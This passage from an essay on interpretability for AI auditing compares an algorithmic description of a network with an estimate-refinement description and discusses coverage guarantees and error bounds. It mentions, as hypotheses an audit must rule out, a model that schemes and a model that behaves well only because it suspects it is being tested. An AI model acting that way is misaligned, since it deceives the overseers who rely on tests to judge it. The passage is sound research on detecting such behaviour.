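On this view, an auditor needs tools that make correct predictions and doesn't have to decide whether the network runs an algorithm or refines an estimate. This is convincing when someone can check the predictions. But if the question is whether a model behaved well because of an unspoken suspicion that it was being tested, there may be no way to settle it by editing the prompt. Karvonen's group points out that interpretability tools are most valuable in such cases.

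The opposing argument is that auditors need to choose a description before they can say they have checked everything. Complete coverage means checking every rule and branch of an algorithm, but for a refinement process it means bounding the error over all the states the model can reach. Testing every branch of an algorithm covers very little if the model's behavior also depends on exact values that the algorithm ignores. Likewise, error bounds around familiar states don't help if a rare prompt moves the model into a basin that no test has reached.

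In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity defends the search for a full understanding of neural networks. The researcher argues that it could distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behavior, such as that a model is scheming or that it is not, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. The researcher concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

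One reader doubts, in a reply to the essay, that the goal is attainable. The reader argues that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require knowing the model in full detail, to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could invalidate the answer. Another reader asks whether a model might have a good explanation for each of many small groups of inputs but none that fits them all. An auditor of such a model would need to know where each explanation applies and whether together they cover every input.

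How much this dispute matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim. One reproducible example is enough to show that a model has a dangerous behavior, whichever description led the auditor to it. To claim that no input triggers the behavior, the auditor has to rule out inputs that nobody has tried. That requires a description that holds over a known range of inputs and has a limit on its error, like the approximate abstractions discussed earlier. For the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, researchers can give such a guarantee for most inputs. None of the work discussed here provides one for a whole language model.
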